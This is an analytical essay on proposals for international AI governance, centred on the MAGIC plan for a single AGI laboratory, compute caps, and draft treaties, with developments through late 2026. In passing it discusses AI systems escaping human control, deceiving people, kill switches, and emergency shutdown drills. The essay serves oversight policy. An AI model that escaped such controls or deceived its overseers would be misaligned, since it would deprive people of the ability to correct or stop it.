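# MAGIC, other proposals for international AI institutions, and Andrea Miotti's later advocacy

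## The international institutions proposed for AI in 2023

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across a wide range of intellectual tasks, though there is no agreed definition. The charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Superintelligence exceeds people in most or all domains. By 2023 several companies were openly trying to build AGI, and a growing number of researchers, executives and politicians thought such systems could do harm that no single country could contain. Many of them proposed new international bodies to deal with the danger.

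A body of this kind needs a way to identify the AI systems that concern it. The usual measure is training computation, the total arithmetic computers perform while a model learns. It is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers, and the totals for the leading models of 2023 had about 25 digits. Training computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do, but a developer can calculate it before training starts, and large amounts require specialised chips that an inspector can find and count.

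*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed a single international laboratory as the only institution permitted to develop advanced AI. Member states would outlaw all training runs elsewhere above a set amount of computation. The paper appeared in October. Over the previous six months, others had proposed milder ideas, most of them modelled on existing organisations.

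Two of MAGIC's three authors had already compared those organisations. Hausenloy and Dennis (2023), in *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models*, a working paper for the United Nations University, described what each does and asked how well it would carry over to AI. Three of them matter most here:

- The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses science. Its experts collect the published research on climate change and report to governments on what it supports. The panel has no power to make anyone act on the reports.
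- The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects. Its staff visit nuclear sites and check that states are not diverting material from peaceful uses to weapons.
- CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, gives its member states shared use of machines that none of them could have built alone. It regulates nobody, and its founders never tried to stop others from building accelerators.

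### Inspection

In May 2023 three of OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed an IAEA for AI in a short statement, *Governance of superintelligence*, which nearly all the other proposals cited. The three leaders thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations.

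Their agency would cover any project above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as computation. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether a developer met safety standards, restrict how widely a developer released a model and set the level of security around it. Tracking computation and energy use would help it find these projects. Below the threshold, companies and open-source projects would carry on without licences or audits. The agency would deal only with existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or its long-term future, and would leave each country to decide matters such as what an AI may say. Companies would first adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily, and individual countries would then put it into law.

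Alongside the agency, the OpenAI statement suggested two ways to coordinate the leading developers. Major governments could set up a project that many existing efforts would join, or everyone could agree to limit how much frontier capability grows each year. Both ideas are steps towards what the MAGIC paper later proposed, but the statement gives each only part of a sentence.

Altman, Brockman and Sutskever opposed stopping superintelligence altogether, which they argued would be "unintuitively risky and difficult". In their view, the benefits were so large that somebody would always want to build it, the cost was falling every year, the number of organisations able to try was rising quickly, and superintelligence was an inherent part of the current technological path. They wrote that stopping it would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail.

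OpenAI had an obvious interest in this conclusion, since it was building the technology. The argument also conflicts somewhat with its own proposal, because an agency that tracks computation and energy use well enough to audit every large project already does much of the surveillance that a ban would need. A ban would still be harder to achieve, since a developer facing closure has a stronger motive to hide than one facing an audit, and a government that would accept inspectors might refuse a ban. But the OpenAI statement contains little more than assertion about how much enforcement a ban would require and who would agree to it.

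On 12 June 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres backed the executives' proposal for a watchdog, as Reuters reported in *UN chief backs idea of global AI watchdog like nuclear agency* (2023). According to Xinhua's *UN chief supports creation of AI watchdog body* (2023), he would be "favorable to the idea" of an agency inspired by the IAEA, but intended first to appoint an advisory body to prepare possible initiatives.

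Hausenloy and Dennis saw the appeal of an AI version of the IAEA. Advanced AI chips, like uranium, come through a supply chain concentrated in a few countries, and the IAEA has helped to limit the number of nuclear-armed states to nine. But they thought such an agency was premature. Nuclear inspectors know what to look for, whereas nobody had agreed on the standards an AI system should meet. Inspecting hardware would require physical access to data centres, which states might not grant. Testing finished models would come too late to prevent dangerous ones from existing, and they estimated that only a few dozen leading experts were doing such tests. The IAEA's own coordinated research projects take a year or two to produce results, by which time the most advanced AI systems have changed. The IAEA also deals with states, while a handful of mostly American companies build the frontier models.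 Hausenloy and Dennis expected the US government to want its own regulators in place before it admitted international ones.

The lack of standards is the most serious of these problems. A limit on training computation partly avoids it, because the inspector only has to count operations, not judge whether a model is safe.

### A single laboratory

In April 2023, a month before the OpenAI statement, Ian Hogarth published an essay in the *Financial Times* titled "We must slow down the race to God-like AI". Hogarth, a technology investor who became chair of the British government's AI taskforce that summer, described a thought experiment called the Island. As Hausenloy and Dennis summarise it, a highly secure facility would build advanced AI, and all other development of it would become illegal. They trace the broader idea of a multilateral effort to build AI to a 2017 proposal by the cognitive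 scientist Gary Marcus. The Island adds the prohibition, which makes it the nearest forerunner of MAGIC.

People who call for a "CERN for AI" can mean quite different things, as Hausenloy and Dennis point out. Some want a joint safety laboratory, where states pool money and researchers to make models safer while companies go on building them elsewhere. Others want a joint laboratory that builds the frontier models itself, in some versions with a legal monopoly. Hausenloy and Dennis accepted that a monopoly, if it worked, would reduce the risk further. They nevertheless expected both kinds of laboratory to fall short, for several reasons:

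- CERN's founders lacked the means to do advanced nuclear physics separately. AI companies have the means already, and they compete for profit, so there is little reason for them to build frontier systems together. Hausenloy and Dennis thought the situation closer to an arms race than to a scientific collaboration.
- Models spread easily and become cheaper to train. By the time states had built a shared facility and enforced its monopoly, frontier AI might run on consumer hardware.
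- Gathering safety research in one place could slow it down, since varied groups tend to make faster progress. They suggested a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction.
- Everything would depend on the consent of the main developers and the governments that host them, above all the United States.

Two people raised these objections at about the same time as they put their names to MAGIC, which is a little odd. The positions are compatible because the two papers have different purposes. The working paper was advice on what the UN could achieve soon, while the MAGIC paper sets political feasibility aside and describes an end goal. But this difference does not answer the objection about spread, which is technical and would apply to MAGIC even if every government signed.

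Hausenloy and Dennis recommended something much smaller for the UN itself. They thought a body like the IPCC was the most promising first step, partly because it would be cheap. The IPCC's proposed budget for 2022 was about $6 million. They acknowledged that such a panel cannot enforce anything, that governments can water down its findings, and that AI companies disclose little for it to study. But in their view the UN lacked the technical staff to regulate AI, though it had the standing to build shared norms and to speak for countries with no AI industry. One norm they wanted the UN to promote was a halt to dangerous research.

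### A map of the options

The most systematic treatment of the subject that year came in July from eleven authors at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, started from the work that might need doing internationally and only then asked what sort of organisation could do it. They listed eight functions. Four belong to research and the spread of technology:

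1. conduct or support AI safety research;
2. build consensus on opportunities and risks;
3. develop frontier AI;
4. distribute cutting-edge AI and help people gain access to it.

The rest concern rules:

5. set safety norms and standards;
6. support countries in implementing them;
7. monitor compliance, for instance through audits and licences;
8. control inputs such as chips, data and the models themselves.

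In 2023 international bodies were doing only a few of these things. The OECD, the G7 and others had begun to build consensus, and standards organisations had made early efforts. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands controlled inputs by restricting sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Ho and colleagues found little support for implementation and little oversight.

They then grouped the functions into four model institutions, each with precedents.

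| Institution | Main work | Precedents | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build scientific consensus | IPCC; its counterpart for biodiversity; the ozone assessment panel | Thin research base; political interference |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards, help states apply them, possibly monitor compliance | International Civil Aviation Organization; IAEA; Financial Action Task Force | Standards lag behind the technology; states may not join |
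| Frontier AI Collaborative | Develop or buy advanced AI and share it | Gavi, the vaccine alliance; the Global Fund; the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank; the Atomic Development Authority proposed after the Second World War | Sharing useful AI may also spread dangerous AI |
| AI Safety Project | Do technical safety research on a large scale | CERN; the fusion experiment ITER | Access to companies' models; loss of safety staff at those companies |

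For the latest assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the Commission's model, 234 scientists from 66 countries drew on 14,000 papers. There was no comparable body of research on the risks of advanced AI, and experts disagreed even on whether AI could cause human extinction. A panel with wide political representation might therefore fail to agree on much, and Ho and colleagues suggested that smaller, less formal groups of scientists might respond faster.

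The Governance Organization could monitor states in three ways, each stricter than the last. States could report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. The organisation could check whether each country has adopted and enforced suitable rules, as the Financial Action Task Force does for money laundering. Or it could detect and inspect large data centres, partly as the IAEA does with nuclear sites. Stricter monitoring would make cheating harder but agreement less likely. Ho and colleagues recall that negotiators struggled over verification for the Chemical Weapons Convention and failed to agree on it for the Biological Weapons Convention. Ho and colleagues also worry that an organisation that tried to govern all uses of AI would achieve little, since billions of people use it daily.

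The Collaborative is the closest of the four to MAGIC, because it could build frontier systems and hold them on behalf of many countries. Ho and colleagues imagined governments offering access to its technology as a reward for accepting regulation, or using its systems to repair security flaws and study threats early. But a model strong enough for this protective work would be especially dangerous if malicious actors obtained it. Poorer countries, which the Collaborative is partly meant to serve, also face obstacles that access to a model does not remove, such as a lack of infrastructure and training.

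The Safety Project's staff would need to examine the companies' most valuable models, sometimes including the weights, the internal numbers that anyone could use to copy a model, and companies might refuse. Ho and colleagues thought that outside access through an ordinary interface would be enough for some research, including the design of safety tests. They also saw a risk in moving safety researchers away from the labs building the systems, and suggested dual appointments as a remedy.

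Ho and colleagues do not recommend creating any of these institutions. They state that their list of functions is incomplete and that they do not argue for their grouping as the most promising one. Their assessments are also conditional. For example, a Governance Organization "may be valuable" if the risks are global and national defences fall short. None of the four institutions would have a monopoly on development. However, Ho and colleagues cite earlier estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed standard falls about tenfold every two years. If that continued, many more actors could build dangerous systems, and the international community might then consider strict controls on inputs.

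Three of the same authors co-wrote *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), which does choose an approach. It proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies or individual AI projects. National regulators would deal with developers, and the organisation would check that each country's regulation met a common minimum. To put pressure on countries to comply, member states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. Aviation offers a precedent, since states can close their airspace to flights from countries that fall short of international standards.

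The scheme has two advantages over an IAEA for AI. Foreign inspectors would not need to enter a company's laboratory, so states would worry less about losing commercial secrets. And if certification itself required a country to enforce the import ban, a state that kept importing from an offender would risk its own market access. The IAEA, by contrast, can only refer a violation to the UN Security Council, which may not act. But the threat works only if the large markets join, and customs officers would need a way to establish where the AI behind a product came from. The scheme also leaves out military and intelligence systems, and it requires international agreement on minimum standards, which Hausenloy and Dennis found lacking.

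### The position in late 2026

Scientific assessment has progressed furthest. The UN now has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which was due to present its first assessment when governments gathered in Geneva in July 2026 for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. PassBlue's *The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side* (2026), an essay published that week, criticised the UN for attending to the demand for AI while neglecting oversight of its supply. Outside the UN, Yoshua Bengio, one of Ho's co-authors, has led the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review first published in January 2025. National AI safety institutes have had an international network since November 2024. They use it to compare methods for testing models, but it has no authority over developers.

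No international agency inspects AI companies. *Governing AI for Humanity*, the final report of the advisory body that UN Secretary-General Guterres announced in 2023, treats the idea tentatively. The scientific panel and the policy dialogue have sections under enhanced cooperation, while the agency appears among the closing "reflections" with a question mark after its name. Guterres has kept asking for oversight. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, he urged states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that this meant common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks, as Xinhua reported in *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails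 for AI* (2026). The lack of such standards had made inspection look premature in 2023.

On 30 November 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to rally behind the principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems, in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He wants the G20 to reach a deal in 2027, during the British presidency. Under the planned agreement, which he calls the "Manchester Compact", people would have to be able to step in and direct advanced AI, developers would report incidents, and outsiders would check that systems are safe, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). The outside checks are the part closest to inspection, but Britain's AI Security Institute said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that no reliable proof exists that they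 will work on more powerful systems, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

All of the 2023 proposals needed the consent of the United States, which has taken a lighter approach. In September 2026, President Donald Trump brought together several leading executives, who signed an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had proposed voluntary action by companies as the first step in their plan.

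No group of states runs a joint laboratory to build frontier AI models either; companies still build them. The closest proposal is a modest one from participants at the Barbados summit, for regional pools of AI chips that would give countries a basic level of computing power. The pools would serve the fourth function on Ho and colleagues' list, access, but companies would still develop the frontier models.

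## MAGIC's plan for a single international AGI laboratory

Miotti first proposed MAGIC publicly in September 2023, in the *TIME* article *We Can Prevent AI Disaster Like We Prevented Nuclear Catastrophe*. He called for a "Multilateral AGI Consortium" that would take AGI development away from private firms. *TIME*'s author note names only Miotti, then head of governance and strategy at Conjecture, a London AI safety research company. Hausenloy and Dennis joined him for the paper, where "Multilateral" became "Multinational". Conjecture published the paper on its website on 13 October.

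In the article, Miotti compares AGI with research on lethal pathogens. Governments ban such research or confine it to laboratories with very high biosafety levels, while most drug research continues under ordinary regulators. MAGIC would likewise take over only the most dangerous part of AI research. Companies could still build narrow systems, such as ones that read medical scans or detect fraud.

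### Why one laboratory

Some of the 2023 proposals relied on testing models after training. Hausenloy and colleagues think this is too late, because an advanced system might improve rapidly during training. They point out that governments control biological weapons without waiting for somebody to build them. For AI, they want constant oversight of training and a way to abort it at the first signs of dangerous capabilities. They conclude that one facility must do all advanced development and that states must ban it everywhere else.

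The timing of audits alone does not support this conclusion, because inspectors could sit inside several companies, watch each training run and have the power to stop it. The paper's better argument for a monopoly is about competition and appears later, in a list of limitations. Systems with more computing power and a direct connection to the internet are more capable and sell better than safer designs, a disadvantage the paper calls a "safety tax". Unsafe designs therefore tend to win while several developers compete. A laboratory without rivals could accept this disadvantage, but only if the ban held everywhere.

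### The four features

Hausenloy and colleagues describe MAGIC as exclusive, safety-focused, secure and collective, and concede limitations under each heading.

Exclusivity means that only MAGIC could train models using more than a set amount of computation. Member states would enforce this limit by ordering cloud companies to block larger training runs by anyone else. Outside researchers could still work on basic problems such as interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. In some versions of the plan, they could also use MAGIC's computing power remotely through a monitored "compute bank". Hausenloy and colleagues concede that computation may become a poorer guide to capability as developers learn to build strong models with less of it, so they would lower the limit over time.

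The focus on safety sets the order of work inside the laboratory:

1. MAGIC would start by experimenting with the largest existing models, which in 2023 meant systems at the level of OpenAI's GPT-4.
2. It would then develop models that match those abilities but are "provably safe".
3. If it succeeded, it would slowly move on to more capable models.
4. If it could not prove a model safe, it would stop building and wait for new evidence or a breakthrough.

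The second step requires a different kind of AI. Current models are black boxes, meaning that even their developers cannot follow the internal computations, and some of their abilities become known only after millions of people have used them. Hausenloy and colleagues want "bounded" systems, where developers know the limits of what a system can do before they run it.

A footnote gives examples of how this might work, beginning with the research agenda of Conjecture, Miotti's employer. The agenda, *Cognitive Emulation* (February 2023), proposed systems that would succeed at a task, such as chess, for the same reasons that people do. Conjecture wanted to reproduce human thought processes, rather than simulate the brain's neurons, using components that engineers understand, and to keep careful track of any component they do not. It compared this with the programming language Rust, in which programmers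 must mark any section of code that lacks the usual safety guarantees. Developers could then keep a system within roughly human abilities, the range for which existing laws and institutions were designed.

Conjecture called its proposal "naive" and did not present it as a full solution. Malicious or careless users could still do great harm with such a system, and the company expected this route to AGI to be slower. Because other developers were racing to build powerful AI, Conjecture withheld most technical details, which makes the idea hard for outsiders to assess.

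Miotti was therefore proposing a world monopoly for a laboratory that might pursue his company's line of research. The paper does not commit MAGIC to Cognitive Emulation, and the same footnote mentions another design, the Open Agency model, which separates an AI's knowledge of the world from its planning and acting. But the connection matters because all of these designs lacked substantial empirical support, as Hausenloy and colleagues admit. They also concede that none could compete with a black-box system given more computing power. Their argument from first principles is that humans are human-level systems and do not automatically cause human extinction. This shows that such systems can exist, but it is little evidence that engineers can build one.

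The MAGIC paper also concedes that research on safer designs could backfire. If MAGIC found a way to get the same abilities from a smaller black-box model and the method leaked, somebody could apply it to the largest models and make them much more powerful. MAGIC would therefore vet its findings before sharing them, even with researchers from member countries.

A more basic problem is that Hausenloy and colleagues never define "provably safe" or say who would judge the proof. Their discussion of MAGIC's benefits uses a looser standard, under which work on general-purpose AI could begin once the laboratory's systems are "deemed to be sufficiently safe". It also has MAGIC begin with narrow scientific systems and turn to general ones later, whereas the safety plan starts with GPT-4, which is already general. The two programmes could run side by side, but the choice of standard would decide what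 kind of institution MAGIC became. It might never get past the second step if it needed a real proof, but if a favourable judgement were enough, member states hoping for economic gains would press for one.

For security, MAGIC would keep its specialised hardware off the internet and behind biometric locks, cameras and patrols. Its scientists would work in separate compartments and accept background checks and monitoring of their private lives. They could go to prison for revealing secrets, and could not join similar AI projects after leaving. The site would be in a neutral country. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest Singapore, which has technical expertise, a stable government and good relations with both the United States and China.

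The MAGIC paper cites the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that a large project can keep a secret. It is a poor example because Soviet spies inside the project passed on details of the bomb, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy in 1949. A trained model is also easier to steal than a bomb, since a thief who copies its weights has the whole product.

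The paper acknowledges that centralising and suppressing research could slow it down. As an alternative, it suggests the same network of fewer than ten laboratories that Hausenloy and Dennis had suggested to the UN, though this would be somewhat less secure. It adds that researchers would not all have to move to one site because they can work remotely, but it is hard to see how they would do that on machines cut off from the internet.

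A treaty would make MAGIC collective. The United States and China might champion it with other early supporters, who would promise from the start that every other country could join. Members would first share scientific advances, perhaps in treating cancer or extending life, which MAGIC could pass on to all of them at almost no extra cost. General-purpose systems might later automate much of the economy, and members would then need rules for dividing the profits.

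The early benefits are a weaker reason to join than the paper suggests. The paper models them on AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins and was developed by a company, Google DeepMind. Narrow systems like it would remain legal outside MAGIC, so a country could get many of the same advances without joining. MAGIC would offer something unavailable elsewhere only once it built general-purpose AI, which might take decades or never happen.

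Hausenloy and colleagues recognise that wide membership conflicts with tight security. They suggest broad participation in the moratorium, with only a limited group taking part in the most sensitive research. A selection process would weigh each scientist's expertise, conflicts of interest and security record, along with the need for international representation. They think countries without access to the research would still join for the economic benefits and greater safety. But these countries would have to trust those with access about what the laboratory was doing.

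The paper does not cover political feasibility or the laws that a ban would need. It offers only a possible route, in which the United States and a few other countries that oversee most advanced development pass national moratoria and later build a treaty on them. The policy researcher David Manheim criticized this omission before the paper came out. When Peter (2023) shared the *TIME* article on a discussion forum, Manheim replied that the key missing part was buy-in from the major countries and companies, not the specific solution. The paper also lacks voting rules, a budget and a procedure for removing a director, which are large gaps for a body with a world monopoly on the most powerful AI.

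### MAGIC and the milder institutions

Ho and colleagues had proposed dividing the work of international governance among separate bodies. MAGIC would combine most of that work in one treaty, but it has no counterpart to their Commission on Frontier AI, which would assess the science.

| Function | MAGIC | AI Safety Project | Frontier AI Collaborative | Governance Organization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
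| Safety research | Main task | Main task | Likely, alongside other work | No |
| Building frontier AI | Yes, as the only developer | No, it studies companies' models | Possibly, or buys access from companies | No |
| Sharing benefits | Among all members | Publishes safety findings; may license inventions | Main task | No |
| Setting rules | A limit on training computation | No | No | Safety standards |
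| Monitoring compliance | Members verify one another | No | Could lend its AI for this | Possibly |
| Controlling chips | Members restrict exports | No | No | Possibly, as a reward for joining |
| Advanced development elsewhere | Illegal | Legal | Legal | Legal, under agreed standards |

The last row shows the decisive difference. None of the four institutions that Ho and colleagues describe would outlaw development elsewhere, so each would have to work alongside companies that are still competing. The Collaborative could at best reduce that competition. Ho and colleagues speculate that a neutral coalition with strong AI of its own might ease a race between states, because falling behind would matter less.

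The prohibition would also resolve their worry about drawing safety researchers away from the companies that build frontier models, because MAGIC would be the only developer and its safety researchers would already work there.

A government could also gain a monopoly without passing a ban. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which examines a project run directly by the US government, notes that it might use so much of the available computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model. This would be easier to arrange than a treaty, but one country would hold the monopoly.

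### Objections to a monopoly

The case for a limit on computation is that nobody knows how to build AI safely beyond a certain level. If that is true, a system that escapes human control is just as dangerous wherever it is built, and guarding the laboratory will not help much. If models just above the limit are safe, countries will want to build them for their own purposes, and if they are not, MAGIC should not build them either, despite its exemption. The public might accept a ban that applies to everyone, but is less likely to accept one that exempts a single privileged group.

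The best reply is that risk depends on how a laboratory works as well as on how much computation it uses. MAGIC would use designs it understands better, increase their abilities in small steps and keep them off the internet. It could also stop for years without losing customers to a rival. This reply is convincing for the early stages, when MAGIC would only reproduce existing abilities, but beyond them it depends on the undefined proof of safety. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, avoids this difficulty. Its draft agreement would halt dangerous advances until development can proceed without catastrophic risks, while people keep access to current, safe applications.

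Central control might also slow safety research, as the paper admits. This would be a serious problem mainly if developers evaded the moratorium, because more dangerous models could then appear before the research was finished, as they can today. If the moratorium held, slower research would delay the benefits of AI, including medical ones, without adding to the danger.

The objection that MAGIC would concentrate power is harder to answer. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a CERN for AI as potentially one of the most radical expansions of international organisations' power in history. Rival countries could build trust through such a body by raising their investments in matching steps. In the worst case, though, an oppressive or illegitimate government could control the technology. MAGIC's only defence against this is its wide membership, and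 most members would have no access to the research.

Supporters can fairly reply that the alternatives concentrate power too. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares several kinds of project on this basis. Companies are less secure than states and lack sufficient safeguards against misuse. A national project could undermine democracy at home, and other states might see it as dangerous and respond by racing or threatening conflict. An international laboratory might be as secure as a national one without giving any single government full control, but only if its rules were good enough.

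The most detailed attempt to write such rules is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, modelled its plan on Intelsat, the international consortium founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, along with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the chip supply. China could join later. The founders would ban frontier training outside the project and hire one or more existing companies to build AGI.

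Each member's share of the votes would depend on its investment. The United States would hold 52% and could settle most questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States could not make them alone. The other members could never outvote it, however. Forethought adds two safeguards in case the United States tried to seize the project. The leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches in the data centres, and each country would hold part of the encrypted model weights. Unlocking the weights would require the consent of two-thirds of the founders.

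These safeguards are far more concrete than anything in the MAGIC paper, but the United States might refuse them. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a newsletter version of the same text, concedes in its footnotes that the country might refuse the kill switches, and offers a milder option in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only those. Its author has also become more hesitant about the whole idea, partly because ordinary commercial incentives now seem more likely to make AI safe.

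Another recent proposal relies on deterrence by many states. An international organisation would gather most frontier computing power into a few monitored sites. A minority of its members, perhaps 30%, could switch the machines off remotely. The sites would be far from cities, so that as a last resort a state could destroy one with missiles if the organisation abused its power. These safeguards would make a takeover of the laboratory much harder. But a minority could also stop the work for reasons unrelated to safety, and a missile strike on a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start the kind of catastrophe the scheme is meant to prevent.

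States may also cheat. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer, as an encouraging precedent. But industry had substitutes for those chemicals, and no government expected refrigerants to give it power over its rivals. The Biological Weapons Convention is a closer parallel, and the Soviet Union ran a vast secret weapons programme after signing it.

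MAGIC's caution would make cheating more tempting. While the laboratory waited for a proof of safety at the level of GPT-4, a country that secretly trained a slightly better model would have the most capable AI in the world. Forethought's project would avoid this by moving faster. It would fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen, to gain a large enough lead to pause at crucial moments. The author accepts that AGI would arrive sooner as a result. Countries that stayed out but trained no frontier models would receive cheap access to the project's AI and a share of its equity, while those that broke the rules would lose all AI-related trade.

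Forethought takes defection more seriously than the MAGIC paper does, but gives up the slow development that was supposed to make the monopoly safe. MAGIC could keep its slow pace only if cheating were very difficult. Hausenloy and colleagues think it could be, because a secret project would need many advanced chips, which member states could track and refuse to sell to countries that broke the rules.

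## The compute cap and the draft treaty of late 2023

MAGIC's monopoly depends on a compute cap, which limits the amount of computation in everyone else's training runs. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a cap of 10^24 FLOP. They argue that cloud companies, which rent out computing power, could enforce it without new monitoring within each country because these companies already track what their customers use. States would then verify one another's enforcement. In the longer term, states would also keep a directory of advanced chips and control exports of the chips, their designs and the equipment used to make them.

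In 2023 there were few developers to monitor. The MAGIC paper quotes the researcher Lennart Heim, who thought that fewer than 100 organisations, and probably about 30, could gather enough computing power to train a leading model.

Cloud companies can police their customers, but Google both rents out computing power and trains frontier models, and Meta trains models in its own data centres. A government would have to inspect these companies itself, and other governments would have to trust its findings or send their own inspectors. Apart from a comparison with an IAEA for AI, the paper does not explain how states would do this.

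### Setting the thresholds

Miotti proposed thresholds for training runs before he put numbers on them. Conjecture's *Priorities for the UK Foundation Models Taskforce* (2023), a July post that the MAGIC paper credits to him, advised Hogarth's new British taskforce to set two. Runs above a "Frontier Threshold" would face closer monitoring, strict reporting and regular audits. Runs above a higher "Horizon Threshold" would be illegal by default, though the government might relax the ban if there were credible plans to predict and control such systems. Companies would register large runs in advance, and the taskforce could halt them. A ban on release alone would leave the developer with a finished model that it could use internally or allow to leak.

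The taskforce chose testing instead. In September, under its new name, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) described its mission as building a research team to "evaluate risk at the frontier of AI". It later became the AI Security Institute, which tests models but cannot forbid a training run. Conjecture had warned that tests cannot certify a model as safe, because evaluators never know what their prompts have missed. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) point out in *International Agreements on AI Safety* that the institute has since said much the same about its own evaluations.

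The MAGIC paper set the ban at 10^24 FLOP in October but gave no figure for the lower threshold. Miotti then wrote two papers with Akash Wasil, a colleague at ControlAI, the campaign group Miotti founded. The first, *Taking control* (2023), addressed the governments due to meet at the UK AI Safety Summit on 1 November. The second, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), presented a draft treaty in November. The original papers credit Miotti and Wasil equally, but the 2025 revisions name only Miotti.

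*Taking control* sorts AI development into three tiers:

- Below a "danger threshold", developers carry on as before.
- Above the danger threshold, a developer must convince a regulator that the risk of extinction is acceptably low.
- Above a higher "moratorium threshold", only MAGIC may develop AI.

The treaty sets the danger threshold at 10^21 FLOP and the moratorium threshold at 10^24.

A worked example gives an idea of the scale. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, can do at most 9.9×10^14 operations a second in the 16-bit number format common in training. A large run might achieve 40% of this, or about 4×10^14 useful operations. With 1,000 chips, the time needed to reach the moratorium threshold is:

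10^24 ÷ (1,000 × 4×10^14) = 2.5×10^6 seconds, or about 29 days

The chips would cost roughly $30 million at 2025 prices. A single chip would reach the danger threshold in the same 29 days, and an ordinary server with eight chips in less than four. Miotti and Wasil expect most AI development to stay below the danger threshold. But with that threshold at 10^21 FLOP, regulators would have to deal with university groups and small start-ups as well as the companies racing to build AGI.

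The case for 10^24 itself is weak. Miotti and Wasil cite a 1998 forecast that computers would match the brain's processing power in the 2020s, GPT-4's high scores in law and university entrance exams, and predictions that AGI was only a few years away. These are reasons to act soon, but none of them supports a particular number. Miotti and Wasil also warn twice that AGI might emerge outside MAGIC if the threshold were too low, although the danger comes from setting it too high.

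They describe 10^24 FLOP as "around the size of ChatGPT". OpenAI has not published a total for GPT-4, but the research group Epoch AI estimates about 2×10^25, or 20 times the cap. The computation used to train frontier models has grown four to five times a year for over a decade, according to *24 Months*, an essay by Liz Kendall, Britain's technology secretary. Three years of such growth from GPT-4 would put the largest training runs of 2026 at between 1.3×10^27 and 2.5×10^27 FLOP, more than a thousand times the cap. This is an extrapolation, since the leading companies publish few figures.

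### Proof of safety and an emergency shutdown

Much of *Taking control* argues against voluntary safety policies, such as the one Anthropic had recently adopted. Under these policies, a company tests its models for dangerous capabilities and decides for itself what precautions to take. Miotti and Wasil object that development continues until somebody finds a danger, that no outsider enforces the policy, and that a company may abandon it if it considers a rival reckless.

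Miotti and Wasil would put the burden of proof on developers, as regulators do in the nuclear industry. Before training a model above the danger threshold, a company would have to present evidence that the model would be safe. It might show that it understands how the system reaches its conclusions, that the system cannot deceive people on its own initiative, or that breaking its safeguards would cost an attacker more than $100,000. But they concede that AI experts do not know how to provide such evidence. Nuclear engineers can estimate how often a pump or valve will fail, but no comparable method exists for large AI models.

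A regulator that insisted on this standard might therefore approve nothing, which would make the danger threshold the effective cap. The treaty sets a weaker standard, under which developers between the two thresholds would need "appropriate regulations and safeguards", such as information security, risk assessments and outside audits. Companies can supply these now, but they do not prove that a model is safe.

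*Taking control* also proposes an emergency shutdown system, which would be useful even without a cap. Regulators would watch for signs of danger, raise an alarm and then order developers or cloud companies to stop a training run or withdraw a model. They would practise every few months. In one suggested drill, officials imagine that a new prompting technique lets ChatGPT users launch dangerous cyberattacks, and they work with OpenAI to take the service offline for a few minutes. Such drills would reveal practical problems, such as not knowing whom to call at night. However, the system could not recall a model whose weights people had already downloaded.

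### The timetable after the summit

Miotti and Wasil wanted one major country, preferably the United States or Britain, to adopt a national cap and a shutdown system immediately. That country would then draft a treaty and present it at another summit six months after the British one (a table in the same paper gives three months). Most of the major AI powers would sign within twelve months.

Before the British summit, they also said that an "adequate" result would include agreement in principle to limit further scaling, meaning the building of ever larger models. The summit's declaration recognised a potential for "catastrophic" harm but contained no such agreement. The next summit took place in Seoul in May 2024, almost exactly on their schedule, but its main result was a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies, the approach that *Taking control* had rejected. When the twelve months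 ended in November 2024, no government had adopted a cap.

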